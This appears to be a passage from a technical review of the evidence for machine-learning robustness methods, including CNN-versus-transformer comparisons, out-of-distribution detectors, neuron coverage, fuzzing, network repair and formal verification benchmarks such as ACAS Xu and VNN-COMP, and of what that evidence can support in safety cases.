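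Around the same time, Hendrycks and colleagues reported a more hopeful result in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They introduced ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, and found that training on artificially transformed images improved performance on it. Taori and colleagues confirmed this with their own measure, effective robustness. A combination of two such methods scored 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, and one adversarially trained model scored 22.7 points and was also more accurate there than its undefended counterpart. Robustness to artificial changes can therefore carry over to some natural shifts, but testing on one natural shift does not show whether it carries over to another.

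The mix of artificial disturbances also matters. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) cites later work by Laugros and colleagues, who found that results on artificial tests correlated much more strongly with results under natural shifts when the artificial tests covered a broad range of disturbances. All 204 models in the earlier study classified ImageNet categories, so the study covers model diversity far better than dataset diversity. Its natural shifts do not include driving in real fog or rain, so a carmaker would have to test separately whether simulated fog predicts errors in real fog.

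### Whether one kind of reliability brings others

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, funded a Stanford study of how five measures of reliability relate to each other. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) gives the technical details. The researchers evaluated more than 500 models on recognising animals, detecting cancer in medical images and classifying land use from satellite pictures. The five measures were accuracy on familiar data, accuracy on shifted data, accuracy under attack, how well a model's stated confidence matched its actual accuracy, and how well it flagged inputs unlike its training data.

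Almost every change to the training improved only one of the five measures. For example, adding edited copies of the training images affected accuracy on shifted data but did not clearly improve stated confidence or the flagging of unfamiliar inputs. The measures were largely independent, apart from a few relationships that seemed specific to one dataset. This fits the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described. Improving all the measured properties may therefore not improve an unmeasured one.

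Pretraining was the most promising exception. Models that started from a pretrained network did better on the reliability measures but were slightly less accurate on familiar data. Their combined score was more than 10 per cent higher than that of models trained from scratch.

The combined score averages five scores between 0 and 1, so it is a poor basis for a safety decision. A model that scores 0.95 on four properties and 0.20 on the fifth averages 0.80, the same as a model that scores 0.80 on all five. If the weak property is accuracy on shifted data and the model is meant for use in many hospitals, the average hides the main danger.

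### Convolutional networks and transformers

When transformers became common in image recognition, several studies reported that they were more robust than CNNs. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) pointed out that some of these studies had compared a CNN of about 25 million weights with a transformer more than three times its size, or had trained the two differently. They instead compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size and almost identical ImageNet accuracy.

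After adversarial training, ResNet-50 had a robust accuracy of 26.4 per cent with ε = 4/255, and DeiT-S had 35.5 per cent. Bai and colleagues then replaced ResNet-50's ReLU activation function with GELU, a smooth alternative that DeiT-S already used. ResNet-50's robust accuracy rose to 35.5 per cent, so the whole nine-point gap had come from the activation function, which either type of network can use.

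Bai and colleagues found that the transformer remained more accurate on shifted images. DeiT-S had 12.2 per cent accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them, while ResNet-50 had 6.3 per cent with the best training recipe the researchers found. This selection is somewhat unfair to ResNet-50, but the transformer also did better on corrupted images and on images with altered textures. Bai and colleagues credited its self-attention, the mechanism by which each piece of the image influences the others.

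A year later, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) challenged this explanation in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*. They gave CNNs three features of transformers, but not self-attention. They cut the image into patches at the start, used larger filters, and removed some activation layers and some normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside a network. All the networks in the table used about the same amount of computation and the same training recipe.

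| Network | Altered textures, accuracy (%) | Corruptions, error score (lower is better) | Artistic renditions, accuracy (%) | Sketches, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 9.9 | 51.2 | 39.2 | 27.7 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 16.2 | 42.8 | 41.9 | 29.1 |
| Redesigned CNN | 18.6 | 42.3 | 45.9 | 33.0 |

The earlier conclusion about CNNs was really about ResNet-50 and related networks. Bai and colleagues had also tested larger and smaller ResNets, but this could not reveal the limitation because all ResNets share the same basic design.

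Even studies that equalise training can contradict each other. *RobustART* (2021) reports that under equal training, transformers are more robust than CNNs to adversarial noise but less robust to natural noise, almost the reverse of what Bai and colleagues found. Whether the networks had adversarial training may explain part of the disagreement. Without it, Bai and colleagues' transformer resisted very small attacks better than ResNet-50, with robust accuracy of 22.1 per cent against 17.8 per cent.

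Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, compared leading transformers with ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, and found that neither was clearly more robust. Both had similar weaknesses, such as relying too much on textures and backgrounds. On this evidence, a developer has little reason to prefer either family for its robustness without testing particular models.

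None of this applies directly to tree ensembles. A decision tree compares each feature with a threshold, so its output stays the same until a change crosses the threshold, and then it may jump. Many attacks on neural networks follow the gradient of the output, which is zero almost everywhere for a tree, so attacking a tree takes a different kind of search. Limits on the size of a change also need to differ by feature. The same limit can apply to every pixel in an image, but not to both age and income in a loan application, and an applicant may be unable to alter some features. A fair comparison between tree ensembles and networks would need the same tabular datasets and the same realistic limits on what an attacker can change.

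### Broader tests from 2025

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* covers far more combinations than the earlier comparisons. It fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks with 19 architectures on six small datasets, using two kinds of adversarial training and three training schedules, to produce 1,440 models. It then measured each model's accuracy on unmodified images, under three kinds of attack and under common corruptions, for a total of 7,200 measurements.

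A CNN came first on all six datasets. If the best CNN and the best transformer were equally good, one or the other would win on all six only about 3 per cent of the time. But five of the datasets consist of ordinary photographs (general objects, aircraft, flowers, pets and cars) and the sixth of satellite pictures, so they count for fewer than six independent tests. The ranking also depended on size, with hybrids of CNN and transformer doing best among the smallest networks. The largest models had about 90 million weights, and all the disturbances were artificial.

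The results also show why studies disagree about whether one kind of robustness predicts another. Across all the models with the longest full training, the average absolute correlation between the five accuracies was about 0.80, whereas Corso and colleagues found their measures to be independent. The five scores are plain accuracies, so a model that is good on undisturbed images tends to score well on the other tests too, an effect that Taori and colleagues removed with β. The average correlation fell to 0.68 among medium-sized networks alone, and to 0.44 for those networks on the pet photographs.

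Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, examined 36 recent vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. On average, a tenfold increase in training data reduced the success rate of attacks by 3.2 per cent, and a tenfold increase in model size reduced it by 13.4 per cent. By this estimate, moving from the smallest training set to the largest would help about as much as making the model ten times larger. These averages are rough because the models also differ in design and training method. Some models trained on carefully selected images resisted attacks better than others trained on far more data.

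They also found that adversarial training of ResNet-50 made it more robust to changes in structure but not to changes in colour. Colour carries meaning on road signs, so the developer of a road-sign classifier would need to test colour changes separately.

### What one dataset and one architecture can support

A fair claim from a single experiment includes the model, the data, the disturbance and its size. Bai and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with GELU correctly classified 35.5 per cent of ImageNet's validation images under a standard set of attacks with ε = 4/255. This result doesn't establish how accurate CNNs in general would be under attack, or how accurate this model would be on traffic signs.

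One experiment can disprove a general claim. For example, the redesigned CNN of 2022 shows that a network does not need self-attention to match a transformer of similar size on these tests. A single success also shows that a technique can work, which may justify testing it more widely. The wider tests should include datasets with different kinds of pixels, so adding Fashion-MNIST's outlines to MNIST would not help much.

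To claim that a product is robust, the developer has to test it on images from the product's own camera, adjusted for brightness and contrast as they would be in use. The developer can then weight the errors from rain or blur by how often each condition occurs.

That weighting does not work for attacks, because an attacker chooses when and where to attack. If a sign classifier has 99 per cent robust accuracy, an attacker can look for the signs in the other 1 per cent and alter only those. The failure rate on the road could then be anywhere from zero to far above 1 per cent, depending on how many attackers there are and how well they choose their targets.

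## Do detectors of unfamiliar inputs and methods of testing networks hold on other data?

Training can't make a network robust to everything, so developers often add a detector that checks each input. When an input differs too much from the training data, the system switches to a fallback, such as slowing the car down or asking a doctor to read the scan. Developers also have to show that they tested the network thoroughly before release, and researchers have proposed ways to measure and improve this testing. Developers usually take both detectors and testing methods from published research, so their safety case depends on the published claims about these methods. If a method fails on the product's own data, the product lacks protection that the safety case assumes.

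### The usual test of a detector

Researchers call an input unlike the training data out-of-distribution (OOD). To test a detector of such inputs, they usually train a classifier on one dataset and check whether the detector can distinguish that dataset's test images from images in another dataset. For example, the detector for a network trained on MNIST's digits may have to flag images from notMNIST, which contains letters in many typefaces. The most common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing scores 50 per cent, and a perfect detector scores 100 per cent.

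Some of these tests are very easy. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that standardises such experiments, divides the unfamiliar datasets into near and far. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the near ones are CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet, which also show objects. The far ones include MNIST, house numbers and textures, which differ from CIFAR-10 even in simple pixel statistics. A program that only checked whether an image was in colour would separate CIFAR-10 from MNIST almost perfectly, but it would be useless in a car. A car's camera is much more likely to record a mattress lying in the road than a handwritten digit, and the mattress would appear in the same light and at the same resolution as everything else.

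The standard experiment also counts an image as unfamiliar only if it shows a new category. A known road sign in thick fog therefore counts as familiar, even if the classifier misclassifies it. Zhang and colleagues added a harder setting, in which the detector must accept altered images of known categories while still flagging new categories, and this was difficult for all current methods. But a developer may want the detector to flag some of those altered images, such as a foggy sign that the classifier can't classify correctly.

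AUROC doesn't depend on how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose a detector flags 95 per cent of unfamiliar images and 5 per cent of familiar ones, and one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar. In 100,000 images it will raise 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. About 98 per cent of its alarms will be false, and a car that slowed down at every alarm would be unusable.

### Which detector is best?

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, compared popular detectors on 16 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets. The simplest, called MSP, flags an image when the network gives a low probability to even its most likely class. ODIN refines this by rescaling the network's outputs and slightly altering the image. The Mahalanobis detector ignores the probabilities and measures how far the image lies from the nearest class inside the network:

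minᵢ (h(x) − μᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μᵢ)

Here h(x) is the list of numbers the network uses to represent image x just before its final layer, μᵢ is the average of these lists for class i, and Σ describes how the numbers vary together.

| Comparison by AUROC | Wins with all the training images | Wins with a tenth of them |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN against MSP | 14 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis against MSP | 14 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
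| Mahalanobis against ODIN | 12 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

ODIN outperforms MSP fairly consistently. Mahalanobis's advantage over ODIN is not statistically significant even with all the training images (sign test, p ≈ 0.08), and it reverses with fewer images, probably because estimating the covariance matrix Σ takes a lot of data. The 16 pairs also amount to fewer than 16 independent tests, since they share three training datasets and one architecture, ResNet-34.

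Tajwar and colleagues used two invented datasets to show why no detector of either type can always perform best. In one, the unfamiliar points lie far from the familiar ones and far from the boundary between the classes. The classifier is very confident about them, so MSP has an AUROC of 0, while a detector based on distance has an AUROC of 100 per cent. In the other, the unfamiliar points lie near the boundary, close to a few stray familiar points. MSP's AUROC is then 100 per cent and the distance detector's is 32.5 per cent. A developer who doesn't know where the unfamiliar inputs will lie can't tell from published rankings which detector to choose.

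Later work with many more detectors supports this. Zhang and colleagues tested nearly 40 methods on ImageNet and smaller datasets, and no method was always best. They also corrected faults in earlier experiments. Some researchers had tuned their detectors on the same unfamiliar images they later used for testing, which made the results look too good. Some dataset pairs also overlapped, so the team removed 1,203 images from the reduced ImageNet that overlapped with CIFAR.

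A detector with a high AUROC may also fail to distinguish between kinds of unfamiliar input. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that several detectors separated CIFAR-10 from many kinds of unfamiliar image, including adversarial ones, but gave the different kinds very similar scores. This matters if the right fallback depends on why the input is unfamiliar. A car might need to brake for an unknown object but switch to another sensor if its camera is faulty.

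### Detectors on driving data

Benchmarks such as Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan test whether a system can mark unfamiliar objects in a road scene. This is much more relevant to driving than spotting a digit among photographs of animals. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) cites both benchmarks.

*Forecasting the Past* (2026) presents a detector of unfamiliar motion for networks that predict how vehicles will move. It uses the gradient, which measures how strongly an example would change the network's weights, and treats a large gradient as a sign that the motion is unfamiliar. The detector did well on all the unusual behaviours tested in Argoverse, a driving dataset, and detected collisions at a simulated intersection almost perfectly. But its results followed different patterns on different datasets, so a developer can't assume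 it will do as well in another city or fleet as it did on Argoverse.

Detectors can also help after a system is released. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes using them to track gradual changes across many inputs, and some of the unusual scenes they flag can go into later training data. A false alarm on a single image does much less harm in these uses than in a car that brakes at every alarm.

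### Does neuron coverage find faults?

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above a chosen threshold. It is modeled on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests run.

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage and recommended it as a guide to how thorough tests are. However, coverage depends heavily on the network and the data. The 10,000 MNIST test images covered 57.7 per cent of the neurons in one network and 83.6 per cent in another, while the test set of a malware dataset covered 100 per cent. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which just 25 random inputs, too few for a thorough test, covered almost every neuron.

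In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues checked whether raising neuron coverage helps to find faults. They modified two attack programs so that the altered images would also activate more neurons, and generated 2,095 sets of tests for eight networks. The data were MNIST, CIFAR-10 and images from a car's camera, which were used to predict the steering angle. Coverage correlated strongly and positively with the number of successful attacks in only 2 of 64 results, and negatively in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural.

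The results are enough to reject the general assumption that raising coverage improves a set of tests. But Harel-Canada and colleagues don't call coverage useless. The faults in their study were all successful attacks, so coverage might still help to find other kinds of fault.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022), a replication by another team, reached a similar conclusion about retraining. It used four datasets and nine networks, and added satellite images because earlier findings might have depended on small pictures. Networks retrained on test images that had raised coverage did not differ significantly in quality from networks retrained on test images that had not. The evidence against neuron coverage is therefore more varied than the evidence for many techniques in this field.

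More recent measures have other problems. NLC, from 2023, uses the variance of neurons' outputs. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that extra tests can lower it. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100, and adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. NLC's inventors proposed ignoring any test that lowers the value, but the result then varies with the order of the tests, by up to 10.42 per cent in Kim and colleagues' experiments. NLC also has no maximum, so a developer can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

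*Revisiting Neuron Coverage and its Application to Test Generation*, a 2020 paper from the Fraunhofer research organisation, describes the link between high neuron coverage and safety in driving as elusive. A safety case that cites a coverage figure needs separate evidence that the figure is related to dangerous errors.

### Fuzzing and repair

Fuzzing means automatically and repeatedly altering inputs until a system fails. In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) start with images that a network classifies correctly and change the brightness or add blur, fog or rain. They keep an altered image for further changes if it raises a coverage measure, and record a fault if the network misclassifies the image. They compared seven coverage measures and three ways of choosing the next image to alter.

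| Dataset | Network | Accuracy before fuzzing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 98.98 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | Spatial transformer network | 92.83 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | Spatial transformer network | 99.69 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 74.00 |

The study has 84 experimental set-ups but only four combinations of dataset and network. All the networks are CNNs, including the spatial transformer network, which learns to rotate and rescale its input and is unrelated to the transformers behind language models. The datasets still include MNIST, one of the most used in the review by Tambon and colleagues. The study uses CIFAR-100 to represent large-scale data, although its images are only 32 × 32 pixels.

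Retraining on the faults raised accuracy on new fuzzed images by 77.53 percentage points on average and lowered it on the original test images by only 0.37 points. The starting accuracy was probably close to zero, since fuzzing collects images that the network gets wrong. The new images came from the same alteration software, so the gain doesn't show that the network could handle real fog.

The choice of coverage measure made little difference to the gain but greatly affected the running time, which ranged from about 128 minutes on average for the fastest measure to more than two days for the slowest. The method of choosing images also mattered. One older method found faults from only 7 per cent of the available starting images, compared with 78 per cent for the method that Vekariya and colleagues propose.

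Another way to correct faults is to repair the network, for example by adjusting only the weights that seem responsible for its errors. You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches*, compared 16 repair methods on five combinations of dataset and network. Their results for two of the methods fell sharply from MNIST to ImageNet:

| Dataset | Network | Layers | Errors repaired by Apricot | Errors repaired by Arachne |
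|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 8 | Over 70% | 12.70% |
| CIFAR-10S (CIFAR-10 with some images in grey) | ResNet-18 | 69 | 2.62% | 4.29% |
| ImageNet | DenseNet-121 | 249 | Failed: accuracy fell by more than 10% | 0.34% |

A third method, GenMuNN, was originally tested only on MNIST. It repaired no errors on the other four datasets. Only half of the 16 methods could be applied to all five combinations without failing or badly damaging the network.

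You et al. conclude that current methods suit small networks better. This is plausible, but they tested only one network per dataset and mostly paired larger networks with harder datasets, so the experiment can't separate the effect of network size from that of dataset difficulty. Running Apricot on a large network trained on MNIST and a small one trained on CIFAR-10S would help separate them. The study also cites interviews in which practitioners said they lacked confidence in repair methods, partly because researchers had tested the methods on different datasets and in different ways.

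### A test with a company's own images

*Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems*, the source of the earlier figures on augmentation papers, is one of the few published studies that include data from a company. It compares ways of altering images to find faults in systems that search for pictures of the same category. It uses CIFAR-10, ImageNet and about 20,000 images in 100 categories from March Networks, a video-surveillance company that also funded the work.

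The study's overall ranking averages the three datasets, which hides any disagreement between them, but the study also reports results for each dataset. The table shows some of these for Titan, a commercial model from Amazon. Each figure compares the odds of a wrong search result for altered images with the odds for unaltered ones. Searches with altered images return twice as many results, which distorts the comparison, so only the order within a column is meaningful.

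| Alteration | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | March Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated weather | 0.947 | 0.212 | 1.216 |
| Dimension reduction (discarding some of the image's information) | 0.945 | 0.192 | 1.197 |
| Rotation | 0.729 | 0.171 | 0.885 |
| Shuffling parts of the image | 0.618 | 0.469 | 1.277 |
| Inverting colours | 0.452 | 0.214 | 1.241 |
| Shifting the image sideways or vertically | 0.255 | 0.166 | 1.136 |

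The ranking of alterations held only partly across datasets. For the 28 simpler alterations, which neither combine different images nor generate new ones, the Spearman correlation with the ranking on March Networks' images was about 0.7 for ImageNet and 0.4 for CIFAR-10. Weather, which the study recommends because it causes many failures and still looks fairly realistic, came first on CIFAR-10, third on ImageNet and fourth on the company's images. Rotation came third on CIFAR-10 and last on the company's images. A tester at March Networks who relied on CIFAR-10 would have spent time on rotation and neglected shifting, which caused more failures on the company's images.

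Some of the apparent failures may not be faults, because the simulated weather changed the CIFAR-10 images so much that a different search result could have been correct. The study also tested each alteration at only one strength, so lighter rain or a smaller rotation could change the order again.

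## Does formal verification work beyond small benchmark networks?

Fuzzers and attack programs test a network on one input at a time, so they can find faults but can't show that none remain. A verifier is a program that checks a whole set of inputs at once. The user supplies a network, a set of inputs and a property the outputs should have for every input in the set. For local robustness, the set contains every image within a given distance of one image, and the property is that the label stays the same. The verifier proves the property, finds a counterexample (an input in the set that violates it) or stops without an answer, usually because it has run out of time.

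The National Academies' verdict that such proofs don't scale to large networks is broadly right, but size is only part of the difficulty.

### Why proofs are expensive

A ReLU unit replaces its input z with zero if z is negative, so a verifier that can determine the sign of z for every unit can reduce the whole network to a linear formula, which is easy to check. If it can't determine the sign for n units, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs to consider, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

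Verifiers avoid most of these cases by calculating bounds. Suppose a unit computes z = x₁ − x₂, where x₁ is 0.7 and x₂ is 0.4. If each input can change by up to 0.1, z stays between 0.1 and 0.5, so the unit is always on and the verifier can skip the case where it is off. If each can change by up to 0.2, z lies between −0.1 and 0.7, and the verifier has to consider both cases. The amount of computation therefore depends on how much the inputs can change as well as on the network.

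When z can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, many verifiers start with an approximation. They allow any output between max(0, z) and

u(z − l) / (u − l)

With l = −0.1 and u = 0.7, this allows outputs of up to 0.0875 at z = 0, where the true output is 0. These errors build up from layer to layer. If the property holds despite them, the verifier has proved it. Otherwise, the verifier splits an undecided unit into its two cases and checks each one, a procedure called branch and bound. A complete verifier would eventually settle every case, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on all cases.

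Other components also complicate verification. A max-pooling layer that keeps the largest of four values can add as many as four cases per block. The sigmoid and tanh activation functions are curved, so splitting them never produces exactly linear pieces.

### ACAS Xu

Aviation's standard test case is ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers verify 45 small networks designed to replace a very large lookup table. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers and handles one combination of previous advisory (five options) and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). It takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs scores for five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system issues the advisory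 with the lowest score.

The 2017 paper on Reluplex, the tool that Xu and colleagues extended to CNNs, lists ten properties for these networks. One is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Researchers check four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 cases. ACAS Xu probably became the standard because the networks are public and small and the properties are meaningful to pilots. Reluplex's published running times also gave developers of later tools a target to beat.

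Tools have since improved greatly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, note that the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the competition, which compares verifiers every year, three tools solved all 186 cases within the limit of 116 seconds per case. But these networks have only five inputs, whereas an MNIST image has 784 and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

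### Eight verifiers on 79 image networks

*Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison on image networks outside the competition. It covers 79 networks from earlier verification papers, 41 trained on MNIST and 38 on CIFAR-10. For each network, the researchers took 100 images and checked with eight complete verifiers whether any change of up to ε per pixel could alter the label. Five verifiers ran on CPUs and three on GPUs, with a limit of one hour per case. The study used about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

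The table shows how many of the 2,500 cases per dataset each CPU tool solved on ReLU networks without max-pooling, with ε = 0.012 (about 3/255). A case counts as solved if the tool found a proof or a counterexample.

| Verifier | Main technique | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | Bounds, plus a search for counterexamples | 1,799 | 841 |
| nnenum | Geometric sets of possible values | 1,754 | 76 |
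| Marabou | Logic solver | 1,001 | 400 |
| Neurify | Bounds, refined using gradients | 871 | 915 |
| BaBSB | Branch and bound | 358 | 307 |

nnenum nearly tied for first place on MNIST and came last on CIFAR-10, while Neurify rose from fourth to first. The Spearman correlation between the two orders is exactly 0. Five tools are too few to establish that the orders are unrelated in general, but anyone who had chosen nnenum for its MNIST results would have been badly served on CIFAR-10.

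The tools also solved different cases. König and colleagues measured this with the marginal contribution of a verifier v to a set V,

MC = s(V) − s(V without v)

where s is the number of cases that at least one tool in the set solves. Neurify solved fewer than half as many MNIST cases as VeriNet, but it had the largest marginal contribution of the five. All five together solved 1,913 MNIST cases, 114 more than VeriNet did alone. On CIFAR-10, there was no case that all five solved. A developer with one network to verify would do well to run several tools in parallel.

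### Proofs and counterexamples

The datasets differ greatly in a way that the number of solved cases does not show. For the cases that at least one tool solved, the next table separates proofs from counterexamples.

| Result on the ReLU networks (2,500 cases per dataset) | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs, CPU tools | 1,744 | 26 |
| Counterexamples, CPU tools | 169 | 946 |
| Proofs, GPU tools | 2,180 | 102 |
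| Counterexamples, GPU tools | 128 | 2,262 |

Most solved MNIST cases were proofs of robustness, while nearly all solved CIFAR-10 cases were counterexamples. Neurify solved 915 CIFAR-10 cases, and at least 889 of them must be counterexamples, because the five CPU tools together proved only 26. An attack program might have found many of these counterexamples without formal reasoning.

The GPU tools proved 2,180 cases on MNIST and 102 on CIFAR-10, but much of this gap arises because the CIFAR-10 networks were less robust. At least 2,262 of the CIFAR-10 cases had a counterexample, so even a perfect verifier could have proved no more than 238. The GPU tools proved 43 per cent of that maximum, compared with 94 per cent of the maximum of 2,331 on MNIST. Verifiers therefore did worse on CIFAR-10 even after allowing for its less robust networks, though by much less than the raw counts suggest.

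König and colleagues ran every tool with its default settings, as a typical user would, and some tools might have done much better after tuning. They also gave each CPU run one core and 3 GB of memory. This may have hurt nnenum, whose developers did not reduce its memory use on convolutional layers until 2026. They tried nine values of ε between 0.004 and 0.04, but these results are for only one. A smaller ε would leave fewer counterexamples and more cases to prove, so the order of the tools could change again.

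The study covers 79 networks but only two datasets, so its model diversity is unusually high and its dataset diversity is low. The networks come from papers on verification, and verification researchers tend to choose networks that their tools can handle.

### What the tools can read

To run the CPU tools, König and colleagues used DNNV, a program that translates a network and a property into the format each verifier needs. It also checks any counterexample by running the network on it. DNNV makes it much easier to try several tools on one network, but it can't extend a verifier to network components that the verifier has no method for analysing. Three of the five CPU tools worked only on ReLU networks. Only VeriNet supported tanh, and only Marabou supported max-pooling.

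Marabou solved 5 of 400 cases on MNIST networks with max-pooling and none of 100 on the one CIFAR-10 network with max-pooling. The GPU tools solved 128 of the MNIST cases and 64 of the CIFAR-10 cases, all 64 by finding counterexamples. On sigmoid and tanh networks, VeriNet solved more than 90 per cent of the MNIST cases and none of the CIFAR-10 cases. Max-pooling is common in CNNs, so researchers who want to report good verification results have a strong reason to leave it out. Verification papers lack model diversity partly because of which networks the tools accept.

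GDVB, a benchmark generator that Dong Xu, David Shriver and colleagues published in 2020, lets researchers study such limits systematically. It starts from an existing network and property and varies features such as the number of neurons, the numbers of convolutional and fully connected layers, and the input size. Training a network for every combination would take too long, so GDVB can choose a smaller set in which every pair of settings occurs at least once. For example, four features with three settings each give 81 combinations, but nine networks can cover all the pairs. Researchers can then see whether a tool starts to fail as networks get deeper or as they get wider, which is hard to tell from published networks that differ in many ways at once. However, the generated networks are all derived from one original network and its task, so GDVB increases model diversity but leaves dataset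 diversity almost unchanged.

### The competition in 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP covers a much wider range of networks. The 2025 competition had 25 benchmarks, each a set of related cases, and seven tools in the final results. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports 30 benchmarks and 13 tools for the next one. Developers see the benchmarks in advance and can adjust their tools' settings for them, so the results show what experts can achieve. Tools gain 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

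The teams that enter tools also vote on the benchmarks. A benchmark goes into the main track if at least half of the teams vote for it, and into an "extended" track if at least one does. A team has little reason to vote for a benchmark that its tool can't read, so this rule favours familiar architectures. In 2025, the main track had 16 benchmarks, including ACAS Xu, while a vision transformer, the large image network VGG16, a traffic-sign recogniser and an object detector were in the extended track. All four entered the main track in 2026, when it grew to 24 benchmarks.

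Teams can also propose benchmarks. The developers of α,β-CROWN, the GPU tool that won in both years, proposed at least seven of the 25 benchmarks in 2025, including the transformer benchmark and both larger tests on small colour photographs.

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks, with proofs before the plus sign and counterexamples after it. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

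| Benchmark | Parameters | Cases | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 per network | 186 | 139 + 47 | 139 + 47 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 125 + 0 | 123 + 0 |
| CNNs, German traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 + 43 | 0 + 36 |
| CNNs, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 + 29 | 127 + 33 |
| CNN, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 137 + 38 | 139 + 38 |
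| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 17 + 1 | 18 + 0 |

Some benchmarks draw new cases each year, so small differences between the two columns are not a measure of progress.

VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger transformer, yet α,β-CROWN solved all of the VGG16 cases and fewer than two-thirds of the transformer's. The VGG16 cases range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. When only a few pixels can change, or all of them by very little, most ReLU units are probably fixed as active or inactive from the start, and the number of parameters matters much less. A benchmark of 18 cases also gives little evidence of how often the tool would succeed on other ImageNet photographs.

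The transformers are far smaller than those in practical use. DeiT-S, the transformer in the robustness comparison by Bai and colleagues, has roughly 300 times as many parameters. Because transformers are so difficult to verify, the designers limited these to two or three layers with three attention heads and replaced the usual normalisation with an easier type. The two networks classify only 60 and 62 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The designers also removed images for which an attack succeeded or a simple proof worked, so the 200 cases are harder than average. Even so, a proof for a transformer of ordinary size looks a long way off.

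The traffic-sign networks are the closest of these to an automotive use, and no tool proved any of their cases in either year. They are binary networks, in which most weights are either +1 or −1. The benchmark allows changes of up to 15 brightness levels out of 255, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for most of the images.

Training networks to be easier to verify makes them less accurate. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network classifies about 95 per cent of test images correctly. Ladner and colleagues include figures for some of the best networks trained to be easier to verify. One classified 83.5 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove it both correct and robust at ε = 2/255 on 66.0 per cent. For a similar network trained for ε = 8/255, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

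The 2026 competition also had two new benchmarks built from the ACAS Xu networks, and a third used some of those networks as a starting point. At least six of the 30 benchmarks used MNIST or CIFAR images. Familiar test cases therefore remain prominent even in the most varied comparison available.

Tool support is improving. Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, ran on every benchmark, and its developers built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. If new verifiers can be written this quickly, missing support for an architecture may become less of an obstacle than the computation the proofs require.

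### Can the proofs be trusted?

Verifiers can contain bugs. The SoundnessBench benchmark tests for them with properties that look true but have hidden counterexamples. In 2025, all 50 of its properties were false, yet NeuralSAT reported proving 12 of them and CORA reported proving 18. Both are established tools that finished in the top four.

Rounding errors make it harder to decide which tool is right when two disagree. In 2025, the tool NNV reported proofs for 190 of 200 CIFAR-100 cases and came first on that benchmark. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth in checking other tools' counterexamples, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong and NNV fell to last. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain some of the 19.

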